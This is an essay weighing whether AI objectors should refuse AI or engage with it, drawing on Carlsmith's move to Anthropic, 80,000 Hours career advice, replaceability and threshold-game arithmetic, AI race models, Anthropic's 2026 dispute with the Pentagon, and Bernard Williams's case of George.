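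Carlsmith believes governments could agree to prevent everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, and he supports a well-designed agreement of this kind. He claims only that, without one, other companies will continue even if Anthropic stops. This is much easier to defend than the claim that AI is unstoppable, and it is all that the argument for joining requires.

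He is less sure how much good his own job can do, because most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its written instructions, and better instructions would not help much with that. He gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. He also disagrees that people who want to restrain the companies should always work elsewhere, because a company can promote restraint by publishing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But an employee helps only if the company does these things and would not have done them without that employee.

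Carlsmith gives a long list of drawbacks to joining Anthropic. A safety researcher's presence may make the public trust the company too much, and the job may restrict what the researcher says or slowly change what he believes. Part of the pay also comes as shares, which creates a conflict of interest because they could lose much of their value if the company slowed down for safety. When a reader asked why he was comfortable with that, he replied that the conflict was real, but that he also cared about what the money could do, for charity and for himself, and would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. Overall he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he says he is less sure than he would like to be.

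The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to reduce such risks, is more selective. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) recommends some safety, security and policy jobs to people who suit them. But 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the development of powerful AI, which it considers a strong reason to avoid them. It also says the hope of changing a company's culture probably should not be a big reason for joining. Many people who say they would be a good influence inside a company have little more than that hope as a reason to join.

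### What counts as engagement

Arguments against refusal often switch between meanings of "engaging" with AI. The word can describe a researcher writing Claude's constitution, a person chatting with Aiden Cinnamon Tea, or someone studying or criticising AI.

In *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (Undark, 2026), the scientists Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu compare refusing AI to abstinence-only sex education, which research has found ineffective or even counterproductive. They warn that ignoring AI will leave people unable to think critically about it, and they recommend public experts who test AI systems, explain them to communities and help to write regulations. Very little of this requires the general public to use AI. The comparison with sex education also supports less than they think, because someone who learns how a chatbot works can still decide not to use one, just as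 pupils who learn about contraception can still decide to wait.

In *Power, Not Panic*, Anderson and Oso similarly tell progressive campaigners that a movement that opts out leaves AI to billionaires and autocrats. In their examples, campaigners use AI for their own work. A group in Mississippi used it to analyse voice memos from canvassers, and another used it to answer a flood of emails from volunteers. Those are good reasons for a short-staffed campaign to use AI, especially if its opponents do. But answering emails faster does not change how AI behaves or who controls it. Anderson and Oso also want movements to demand transparency and legal protections, which movements could do without using AI.

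Someone can therefore refuse a product and still challenge it. How well this works depends on the person's position.

*Refusing Educational Technology*, by Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, describes a schoolteacher whose district ordered every teacher to attend lesson-planning training sponsored by a generative AI company. She could not cancel the training or control the budget, but she joined other teachers and university researchers in investigating whether the product would help with a real problem in their teaching. Investigating whether it was useful, rather than assuming so, was a more serious challenge than attending quietly or staying at home. The inquiry may well have involved using the product, so she refused to adopt AI on the company's terms but did not necessarily refuse to use it.

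Unions can get further because they can withhold something that employers need. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI. According to Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, months of picketing won a contract that gave writers, rather than their bosses, power over how AI entered their work. The writers withheld scripts, and it made no difference whether any of them paid for a chatbot. They gained influence over the use of AI in one industry, though not over how OpenAI trains its models. A union whose members were easy to replace would have had less leverage.

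Safety researchers have a harder choice. A researcher can turn down Anthropic and work for a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. But 80,000 Hours points out that company staff get stronger models, more computing power and more information, and some research is impossible without them. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* names two former OpenAI employees who now influence AI from outside the company. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Because both had worked at OpenAI, their careers are better evidence for leaving a company than for never joining one.

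A safety researcher who refused to use AI models at all would struggle to study them. Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty when they disagree about what AI can do. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes an open letter in which 419 researchers from 38 countries rejected generative AI for every phase of reflexive qualitative analysis, a method that relies on the researcher's own interpretation of material such as interviews. Goh replies that careful users are finding that the tools can help with meaning. The signatories can refuse on principle, but somebody will have to test the tools to show that Goh is wrong about them.

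### The case for refusal in schools

Shah and colleagues, nine education researchers, offer the most careful defence of refusal. They criticise what they call critical optimism, the view that AI does serious harm but people can use it for good with the right safeguards. One university syllabus they quote warns students that using AI models makes them complicit in theft, then encourages them to use the models to produce better work faster. The researchers ask what purpose the warning serves. In their view, critics who always end up accepting the technology give its promoters "an implicit green light".

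The researchers define refusal as keeping a technology out of a place where one can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. A teacher can explain to pupils why companies want AI in schools and tell them that declining to use it is a legitimate choice. Teachers can also avoid orders from above, as the teacher in the training dispute did. A superintendent can run a small trial before signing a long contract, and a school board can demand independent research before it buys. The researchers reject a universal "no" and agree that the spread of AI through society is virtually impossible to stop, but they do not think this obliges any particular school to accept it.

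There are long-standing reasons for their caution. Thomas Edison claimed in 1913 that films would soon replace schoolbooks. In 2012, undergraduates struggling with mathematics took online courses intended to help them, and fewer passed than in a control group. Shah and colleagues find no consistent evidence that generative AI improves learning, and cite studies in which students came to rely on it too much. Several of those studies appeared in 2024, and students now have far more capable models. These models might be better tutors, but they also make it easier for students to avoid the work.

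Moore and Ogbunu's best reply is that refusing AI in poor districts' schools would add to inequality, because richer pupils would still use it at home to write college essays and learn languages. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* adds that resistance alone cannot prepare students for workplaces where AI is already common. A school cannot keep its pupils away from AI by declining to buy it. Waging Nonviolence cites a College Board figure that about 84% of American high school students used generative AI for schoolwork by May 2025.

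These replies support teaching pupils about AI more than they support buying it. A school could teach pupils about AI and still refuse a contract, and Shah and colleagues want pupils to study the technology critically. Much of what Shah and colleagues call refusal, including trials and demands for evidence, is what Moore and Ogbunu would call responsible engagement. But the two sides disagree about what a school should do while evidence is lacking. Shah and colleagues would keep the product out until somebody shows that it helps, as regulators do with a new cancer drug.

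Their green-light claim has less support. They infer that promoters take comfort from critics who remain hopeful, but the companies had strong commercial reasons to sell to schools whatever critics wrote.

### Whether refusal can hurt the companies

Waging Nonviolence, an American publication for social movements, made a more combative case in June 2026. It argued that AI companies had bet huge sums years before their businesses would be profitable, and were now bluffing when they claimed that AI would benefit humanity and that nobody could stop it. On this view, the investments may fail and the companies may have to fold if objectors merely slow AI down, even if they don't abolish it.

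This is partly right. Anthropic would find it very hard to meet its computing commitments if its growth stopped. Waging Nonviolence gives examples of products that failed for lack of interest, including OpenAI's video generator Sora. Harvard cancelled a contract for ChatGPT after fewer undergraduates than expected used it. People can evidently make a particular product fail by not using it, although the students who ignored Harvard's ChatGPT may have been using something else.

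But the demand that the companies claim is at least partly real. The customers behind Anthropic's rapid growth presumably find its models useful. Local campaigns have had more success against data centres, and Waging Nonviolence cites a report that they stopped or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025. But a company that loses a site in one town may build in another, so that figure doesn't measure how much the campaigns reduced AI development overall.

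A crash would not necessarily achieve what objectors want, either. The chips and trained models would still exist, and a bankrupt company would have to sell them to a buyer who might be more or less careful than it was. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (2026), Britt Paris, who studies the economics of internet infrastructure, expects ordinary people to suffer most when a bubble bursts, because their pensions are invested in it. She means this as a criticism of the companies, but objectors who hope for a crash have to consider it too.

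### Whether inevitability is a sales claim

Paris mainly attacks the belief that nobody can stop AI. She regards it as a message for investors, since a technology certain to succeed looks like a risk-free investment. She says promoters of railways and the dot-com boom raised money the same way. If AI were inevitable, companies would hardly need to push it on people through advertisements and settings that are difficult to turn off. She thinks AI will not be everywhere if enough people decline to use it, and that rejecting the belief that it is inevitable is the first step towards organising.

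Companies have used this language. Dario Amodei called the arrival of very powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz noted that the essay, which warned of grave dangers, also presented Anthropic as the one company worrying about them aloud. Amodei may be sincere, but his company gains customers and investors if people believe him, so his word alone is not enough reason to accept the claim.

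People who stand to gain from an argument can still be right. The essay on AI shutdown makes a similar attack on AI's opponents, suggesting that some professionals object because they fear losing status. Some probably do, but their criticisms could still be correct. Paris's own comparisons are awkward for her argument because railway promoters misled investors, many of whom lost money, yet the railways still got built, as did the internet after the dot-com crash.

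A prediction like this can also help make itself true. If every company builds because it expects its rivals to build, each gives the others more reason to continue. Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff were locked in such a race. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* objects to journalists routinely describing AI as a race, because ordinary people have been drafted into it without their consent. The more than 1,300 employees who asked for tools to slow automated AI development evidently did not think the pace was fixed.

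Much of this dispute comes from the words "whatever the objectors do". AI development will almost certainly continue without any single subscriber or engineer. Whether it would continue without all the objectors acting together is an open question, and Paris is talking about them when she writes "if enough of us don't engage". Her opponents often answer with the case of the lone individual. Paris makes a leap too, because one person's refusal does not cause thousands of others to refuse. A fair comparison is between one person joining and one person refusing, or between a thousand of each.

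*Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), a blog post urging people to refuse AI, cites collective successes such as removing lead from petrol and asbestos from walls, despite fierce opposition from people who profited from them. These cases show that a profitable technology can be stopped. However, laws did more than individual shoppers to bring about these changes, and drivers kept their cars after the lead was gone. The cases are therefore better evidence that governments can force companies to make AI differently than that refusal can make it disappear.

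### All objectors, or some of them

The argument concludes that objectors should take part, which seems to mean all of them. That would require all four claims to hold for the teacher, the subscriber who cancelled and the engineer. The conclusion is hard to believe, because most of these people have no obvious way to influence a model by using it, and some can do more by withholding what they have.

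The weak conclusion is that some objectors should take part. It holds if even one suitable person has a suitable job to take, and 80,000 Hours argues for little more than this. But it doesn't justify criticising those who refuse. Even if Carlsmith was right to join Anthropic, it doesn't follow that the screenwriters were wrong to strike or that a novelist is wrong to cancel her chatbot subscription. People who attack refusal in general often defend the weak conclusion and then speak as though they had established the strong one.

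The evidence needed for each claim also depends on who is deciding. If the claim is that AI will go ahead regardless of one engineer, it would help to know whether the company would replace that engineer with someone equally good without losing time, a question known as replaceability. For a large group, researchers would have to look at cases in which many people withheld work, money or permission, and check whether development slowed overall or merely moved elsewhere.

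A claim of influence from inside needs evidence of a traceable change, such as a different rule for a model or a delayed release, and some reason to think it would not have happened without that person. An employee's own account is useful but not sufficient, since few people conclude that their own work made no difference. The claim that outsiders cannot do as well needs a comparison with unions, regulators, journalists or independent researchers working on the same problem. Showing that most boycotts fail is not enough if most attempts to change a company from inside fail too.

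The harm of engaging is the hardest part to measure, because objectors disagree about what it is. An artist who thinks the companies stole her work will count every subscription as a payment to thieves. A researcher who fears human extinction will care far more about whether a job brings dangerous AI closer, even by a few weeks. Each would need a different amount of influence to justify engaging, and for some objections no amount would be enough.

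## Whether it would happen anyway without you

An engineer considering a job at Anthropic can be fairly sure the company will train its next model with or without her. Her decision may still matter, because she might do the job differently from whoever would otherwise get it. Her counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she didn't.

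### One person and one job

To estimate that effect, she starts with her own contribution to AI safety and subtracts what her replacement, the person the company would otherwise hire, would have contributed. She then subtracts how much more she speeds up AI than the replacement would have. Taking the job also leaves the replacement free to work elsewhere, so she adds the value of that person's next job. Finally, she subtracts the value of the best thing she could have done instead.

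Effect = (S − S′) − (A − A′) + D − B

S is how much she contributes to safety, and A is how much she speeds up AI. S′ and A′ are the same quantities for her replacement. B is the value of her own best alternative, and D is the value of the displaced candidate's next job. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | S and S′ | A and A′ | D | B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else would take the job | 10 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
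| The same, but her alternative is worse | 10 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Nobody else would fill the post | 10 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 0 | 5 | −3 |

In the first case, she would do 4 points more for safety than the candidate who would otherwise get the job, and would speed AI up by only 1 point more. She should still turn the job down, because she would give up other work worth 5 points and that candidate would make up only 1 of them.

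Only her alternative changes in the second case. Perhaps the government institute she hoped to join has stopped hiring. So the same job can be right for one person and wrong for an equally able colleague who has a better offer.

In the third case, the company would leave the post empty without her. This makes the job less worth taking, though people often assume the opposite. Her whole safety contribution now counts, which adds 6 points, but so does all of her acceleration, which subtracts 7, and she loses the 1 point from the displaced candidate. If the job involved no acceleration, it would be worth +5 to her if the post would otherwise stay empty, and 0 if someone else would fill it.

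The safety researcher gets 8 points of acceleration because safety work can speed AI up. 80,000 Hours points out that a model that does what people want is more useful and attracts more investment. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours thinks that scaling models up probably adds the most acceleration, and that fine-tuning finished models or building applications adds less.

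It is also uncertain whether speeding up AI is harmful overall. If companies slowed down now while chip makers kept producing chips, developers might later have so much spare computing power that AI improved very suddenly, leaving less time to study each new generation. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but still thinks it is a reasonable rule to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI.

Philosophers were discussing replaceability long before AI companies existed. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do it otherwise. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill argued that many people could do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it than by working for a charity. The charity would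 usually have hired someone almost as good, whereas the next candidate for a job in finance would probably have kept the money. Both papers also deal with an objection the formula leaves out, that some work is wrong even if someone else would do it.

### Reasons to distrust the calculation

80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. A company that offers someone a job probably judged her better at it than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she will do more harm than that candidate would have. In the formula, an offer is evidence that A is larger than A′. The same reasoning favours taking safety jobs, where an offer suggests that S is larger than S′.

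High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of skilled people. Such a company may hire both candidates, so that accepting a job displaces nobody and adds to the work done. This brings the engineer closer to the third case than the first. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to carry much weight in a decision.

With the invented numbers, if the replacement would have contributed 4 to safety instead of 6, the effect in the first case would rise from −1 to +1. The engineer has probably never met the replacement, and she has an obvious motive for thinking that they care less about safety than she does.

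Some people who advise engineers never to work at a frontier AI company say that the argument "better me than the alternative" rests on three assumptions: that the engineer won't advance AI any faster than the person who would otherwise take the job, that she will noticeably improve safety, and that she could do nothing better elsewhere. They accept that the first may be true, but would not want humanity's future to depend on her being no better at the job than someone else. They doubt the second because commercial pressure pushes safety research towards whatever helps the next product. They think the third is plainly wrong because many policymakers are privately worried about AI, most of the American public supports regulation, and a crisis could change policy quickly.

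Their reply to the third assumption is the strongest, because people who compare themselves with a replacement easily forget to compare the job with their other options. But it applies only to people who would be good at policy work or could do their research elsewhere. Their doubt about safety research is less decisive than it looks, because if commercial pressure makes everyone's safety work less useful, it reduces the replacement's contribution as well as the engineer's, and the difference between the two is what matters.

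### When refusal works only if others join

The formula treats everyone else's decisions as fixed. That assumption fails for a group of objectors, because each member's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists call this a threshold game if joint action succeeds only once enough people join.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 engineers at a company object to a project, and that the company cannot finish it if 60 of them refuse to work on it. Each engineer values stopping the project at 10, but would lose 3 in pay and goodwill by refusing, whether or not the project stops. An engineer who expects only 20 colleagues to refuse would lose 3 without stopping the project, so she keeps working. If everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses, the company finishes the project, and each engineer can truthfully say that it would have happened without her.

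But if 59 colleagues refuse, one more refusal stops the project, and the person who makes it gains 10 and loses 3. None of the 60 then has a reason to go back to work, because the project would start again. The same engineers with the same values can end up in either situation, depending on what they expect of one another. In the first situation, each engineer is right that the project will go ahead without them, but only because the others believe the same thing, and it would stop if 60 of them refused.

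An engineer doesn't need to be certain that her refusal will stop the project. With these numbers, refusing is worthwhile if the chance that it will is above 30%. If she also counts the benefit to everyone outside the company, and so values stopping the project at 3,000, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

Engineers can also change what they expect of one another. Each could sign a pledge to refuse only if at least 59 others sign, which carries very little risk if too few people do. OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in 2023 when they got Altman reinstated, which a single resignation would hardly have achieved, although they were not asking the company to slow down.

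A company can counter a collective refusal by recruiting. If it could quickly hire 30 engineers who did not object, stopping the project would take 90 refusals instead of 60. Replaceability therefore matters for groups as well as individuals, but it is much harder to find 60 experienced engineers in a month than to find one.

Many effects have no threshold. If AI companies are as short of skilled people as 80,000 Hours thinks, each engineer who stays away slows them slightly, whatever the others do. In an example from Glover's paper, a hundred bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but by the end all of them have lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though nobody could perceive what he did. One ChatGPT subscription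 similarly has an effect too small to notice, but it adds to the total.

### The less careful rival

For a whole company, the claim that AI will happen anyway is usually a warning that a less careful rival will build it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read by people who worry about AI, made this argument before ChatGPT existed. It argued that campaigners who shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that respond to shame, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If these slowed down, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. The post compares OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook doing so in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates the author admits are made up.

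The author also admits that if stopping the careful companies delayed superintelligence by thirty years instead of four, researchers might use the time to learn how to make it safe. The argument is therefore strongest when rivals are close behind. They were close behind in 2026, if Epoch AI's four-month estimate for open-weight models is right. A leading company that stopped now might delay superintelligence very little, though its rivals would lose a competitor whose methods they could copy.

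Predicting who the rival will be is harder. Facebook, now Meta, stayed in the race, but Salesforce never became a frontier AI company, and xAI did not yet exist. The careful companies may also change. People who already belonged to the AI safety movement, or shared its worries, helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The author thinks that creating OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind, and that Anthropic would probably lose its caution over time. If so, founders who hoped to make AI safer added to the competition that companies now give as their reason for hurrying.

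Joe Carlsmith tried to compare a world with Anthropic to a world without it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He felt worse about the world without it, but warned that anyone making the comparison must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Some of its safety researchers might work for governments, universities or other AI companies. This is term B from the engineer's formula, applied to a whole company, and it could be large, since Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's concentration of safety researchers is a real concern.

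### Carlsmith and the prisoner's dilemma

Critics of the companies often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they compete than if they both hold back. An AI company in this position has a selfish reason to race even though all the companies would prefer that nobody did.

Some philosophers think a player can escape the dilemma by considering what people who think like her will choose. If two companies reason the same way, they will probably reach the same decision, so each should choose what it wants both to do. On this view, Anthropic should stop because it wants every company to stop.

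Carlsmith replies that this works only if the other companies' decisions are linked to Anthropic's. Some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would press ahead even if everyone else agreed to hold back. Anthropic's restraint would then be no evidence that those companies will hold back too, and Anthropic could not expect them to follow its example.

This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic ought to stop on principle without an agreement. It is less useful against people who want an agreement, because a government could force an unwilling company to comply, and Carlsmith supports that. It also doesn't show that racing is Anthropic's best response to a reckless competitor. If Anthropic's models give that competitor a reason to hurry, it may move more slowly without them. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out at some point and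 put all its effort into advocacy and public safety research. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do so despite commercial pressure.

### What one more competitor does to a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill at building AI and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

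The danger is easiest to calculate in the harshest version, where every team knows the others' skill and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The second-best team then has nothing to lose by giving up all care. The leader's care can't exceed its lead in skill, or the second team would finish first. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, two teams are a third apart on average, so the chance of disaster averages two in three. With three teams, the best two are a quarter apart on average, and the risk rises to three in four. With five teams, it is five in six.

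Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams can also raise the danger under milder assumptions. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's skill, because a team with a narrow lead then knows that it could lose that lead by being careful.

Critics can use the model to object when a safety-minded group founds another AI company. But the risk does not necessarily fall when a company leaves. In the harshest version of the model, the average risk with three teams is three in four. If the second-best team drops out, the risk falls to one in two, because the leader's nearest rival is further behind. If the leader drops out, the risk stays the same, because the other two teams race each other with the same average gap as before. The risk also stays the same if the weakest team leaves.

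These figures should not guide a real decision, because the model leaves out too much. Every team in it is equally willing to skimp on safety, so it cannot represent a company that cares more about safety than its rivals. In the model, a team that insisted on full care would lose to one that took none. The model also leaves out any benefit from delay, although slower progress could give researchers time to make every team's AI safer. Finally, it leaves out how one company can influence another. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's 2023 policy on testing models for danger led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

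### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and its rivals had an immediate chance to replace it. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions, Common Dreams reported.

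*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) set out two uses of AI that Anthropic would not allow. One was mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei argued that the law was too weak a safeguard, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He said such weapons might eventually be necessary, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He had offered to work with the department on improving the AI's reliability, but the department had not accepted.

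Anthropic refused to supply Claude for two uses, but it was not trying to keep AI away from the military. Amodei praised the military's other uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and promised a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier. Anthropic later repeated that it did not want to take part in operational decisions.

According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had never applied to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

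On 27 February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began carrying out the threat to blacklist Anthropic. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

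### What OpenAI agreed to

Late that night, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the deal included the same two conditions Anthropic had insisted on.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows the department to use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected, but it also announced three prohibitions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists them as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. According to CDO Magazine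 (2026), intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract.

OpenAI relies partly on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices in the field, where someone might build them into a weapon, and uses classifiers to detect prohibited requests. It claimed that these arrangements gave its agreement more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and said that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk.

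If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for. It may have objected mainly to a supplier having the final say over what counts as acceptable use, and it may also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI's limits hold, because the work is classified. These limits matter most for surveillance using data the government can buy legally, where a promise to obey the law adds very little protection.

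### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the court in California ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked the broader designation, calling the government's record of reasons "slim". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise military systems.

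On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's second designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers interference by "any person". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and within the contract. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but this ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using the model.

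The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

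Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling to the rest of the government. On 27 October it announced a 40% discount on usage for federal, state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). The company says that around 500 of these bodies use Claude.

### How replaceable Anthropic was

Anthropic could not have kept AI out of the American military by refusing. OpenAI had a deal within a day, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The argument's first premise, that it would happen anyway without you, was therefore true of military AI in general.

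Replacing Claude took much longer than signing a contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, while banning contractors from using the model, and set itself a 30 September deadline to end all work with the company. A customer that could switch at once would hardly have considered forcing Anthropic to stay. For those months, the Pentagon was like an employer with a post that nobody else could fill.

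It is less clear that a rival took over the two uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it prohibits both. If it keeps to that, the Pentagon found a new supplier without gaining what Anthropic had withheld, which would count against the argument about careless rivals. Anthropic's public refusal may have helped by making it embarrassing for OpenAI to accept weaker limits the same night. But OpenAI might have insisted on its limits anyway, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell.

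Refusing also hurt Anthropic. It told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though Harris and Cho note a surge in public use of Claude. It also lost influence over how the Pentagon uses AI, since OpenAI now runs the classifiers.

The Pentagon would have been in a much weaker position if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all rejected the words "all lawful purposes". A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so some staff might have liked that. But they filed it in their personal capacities, and Google's AI was among the systems the Pentagon had approved by May. Anthropic was like an engineer who refuses before enough colleagues have joined her.

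The appeals court has since made it riskier for another company to refuse as well. According to Mondaq, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. OpenAI's safeguards also restrict what the military can do, so the Pentagon could try to use the same reasoning against OpenAI if it came to dislike them. This risk gives suppliers a stronger reason to give way, and as more of them do, any one supplier can achieve less by refusing.

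## Whether taking part is permissible even when it helps

An engineer may conclude that she would do more good at Anthropic than anywhere else and still feel that she should not work there. She cannot decide whether to trust that feeling by calculating her counterfactual effect, because the calculation compares only outcomes. The best-known philosophical case on the subject is also about a scientist with a job offer.

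### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist doesn't much like them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would go to a rival who has no scruples and would advance the research faster.

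Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces, so they would say George should obviously accept. His family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. Utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what he fails to stop his rival doing as for what he does himself, whereas most people think that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

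Williams connected this idea with integrity, by which he meant the fit between a person's actions and the commitments he has built his life around. If George must drop his opposition to weapons whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions depend on other people's projects, and his own convictions count only as one more preference to weigh.

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can reply that George is being self-indulgent. Faster weapons research could kill people, and George's clear conscience would not help them. Williams found this charge powerful but thought it proved little. Calling George squeamish treats his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, but he sees it as a judgement that the work is wrong, and the charge doesn't show that this judgement is mistaken.

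Other consequentialists try to defend George's refusal by calculating its long-term effects. A committed opponent of weapons may vote, protest and argue against them for decades, and the world could lose all of that if he gave up the commitment for one job. But this again justifies his refusal only if it has better consequences than taking the job, and it would not if the rival candidate were dangerous enough.

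Williams did not think a person should always put integrity first. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. He gave no rule for how much harm a person must be able to prevent before he is justified in acting against his convictions.

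### How an AI safety job differs from George's

A safety researcher with an offer from Anthropic hears much the same argument as George, that the company will train its models anyway and the next candidate may care less. But George could help only by doing weapons research less zealously than his rival, whereas Anthropic would pay the safety researcher to reduce the danger. George is more like an engineer who takes a job making models more powerful because she expects to be more careful than whoever else would get it.

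George also opposes chemical weapons altogether, whereas many safety researchers want advanced AI eventually and object only to building it before anyone knows how to make it safe. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's constitution, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that humanity will need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come near its full potential. He can join the company without betraying that conviction, but an artist who thinks the models are built on theft would betray hers by joining. Williams's argument therefore gives her a reason to refuse that Carlsmith doesn't have.

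A safety researcher's choice differs from Jim's, though it may feel closer to his than to George's if AI could kill everyone. Jim knew what would happen if he accepted, whereas nobody knows whether a particular researcher will make AI safer. The villagers were begging Jim to accept, but most of the people at risk from AI never asked Anthropic to take chances on their behalf. Anthropic also helps to create the danger its researchers are trying to reduce.

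### Complicity by degrees

Aid organisations faced a similar problem in 1994, when people who had carried out the Rwandan genocide controlled the refugee camps where the organisations were working. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin discuss that case and others in which helping people also means helping wrongdoers.

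*On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must affect the wrong, or at least be able to affect it. People who commit a wrong together are partners in it, and each bears full responsibility. Someone who merely pardons a wrong after it is over has not contributed to it, so he is not complicit.

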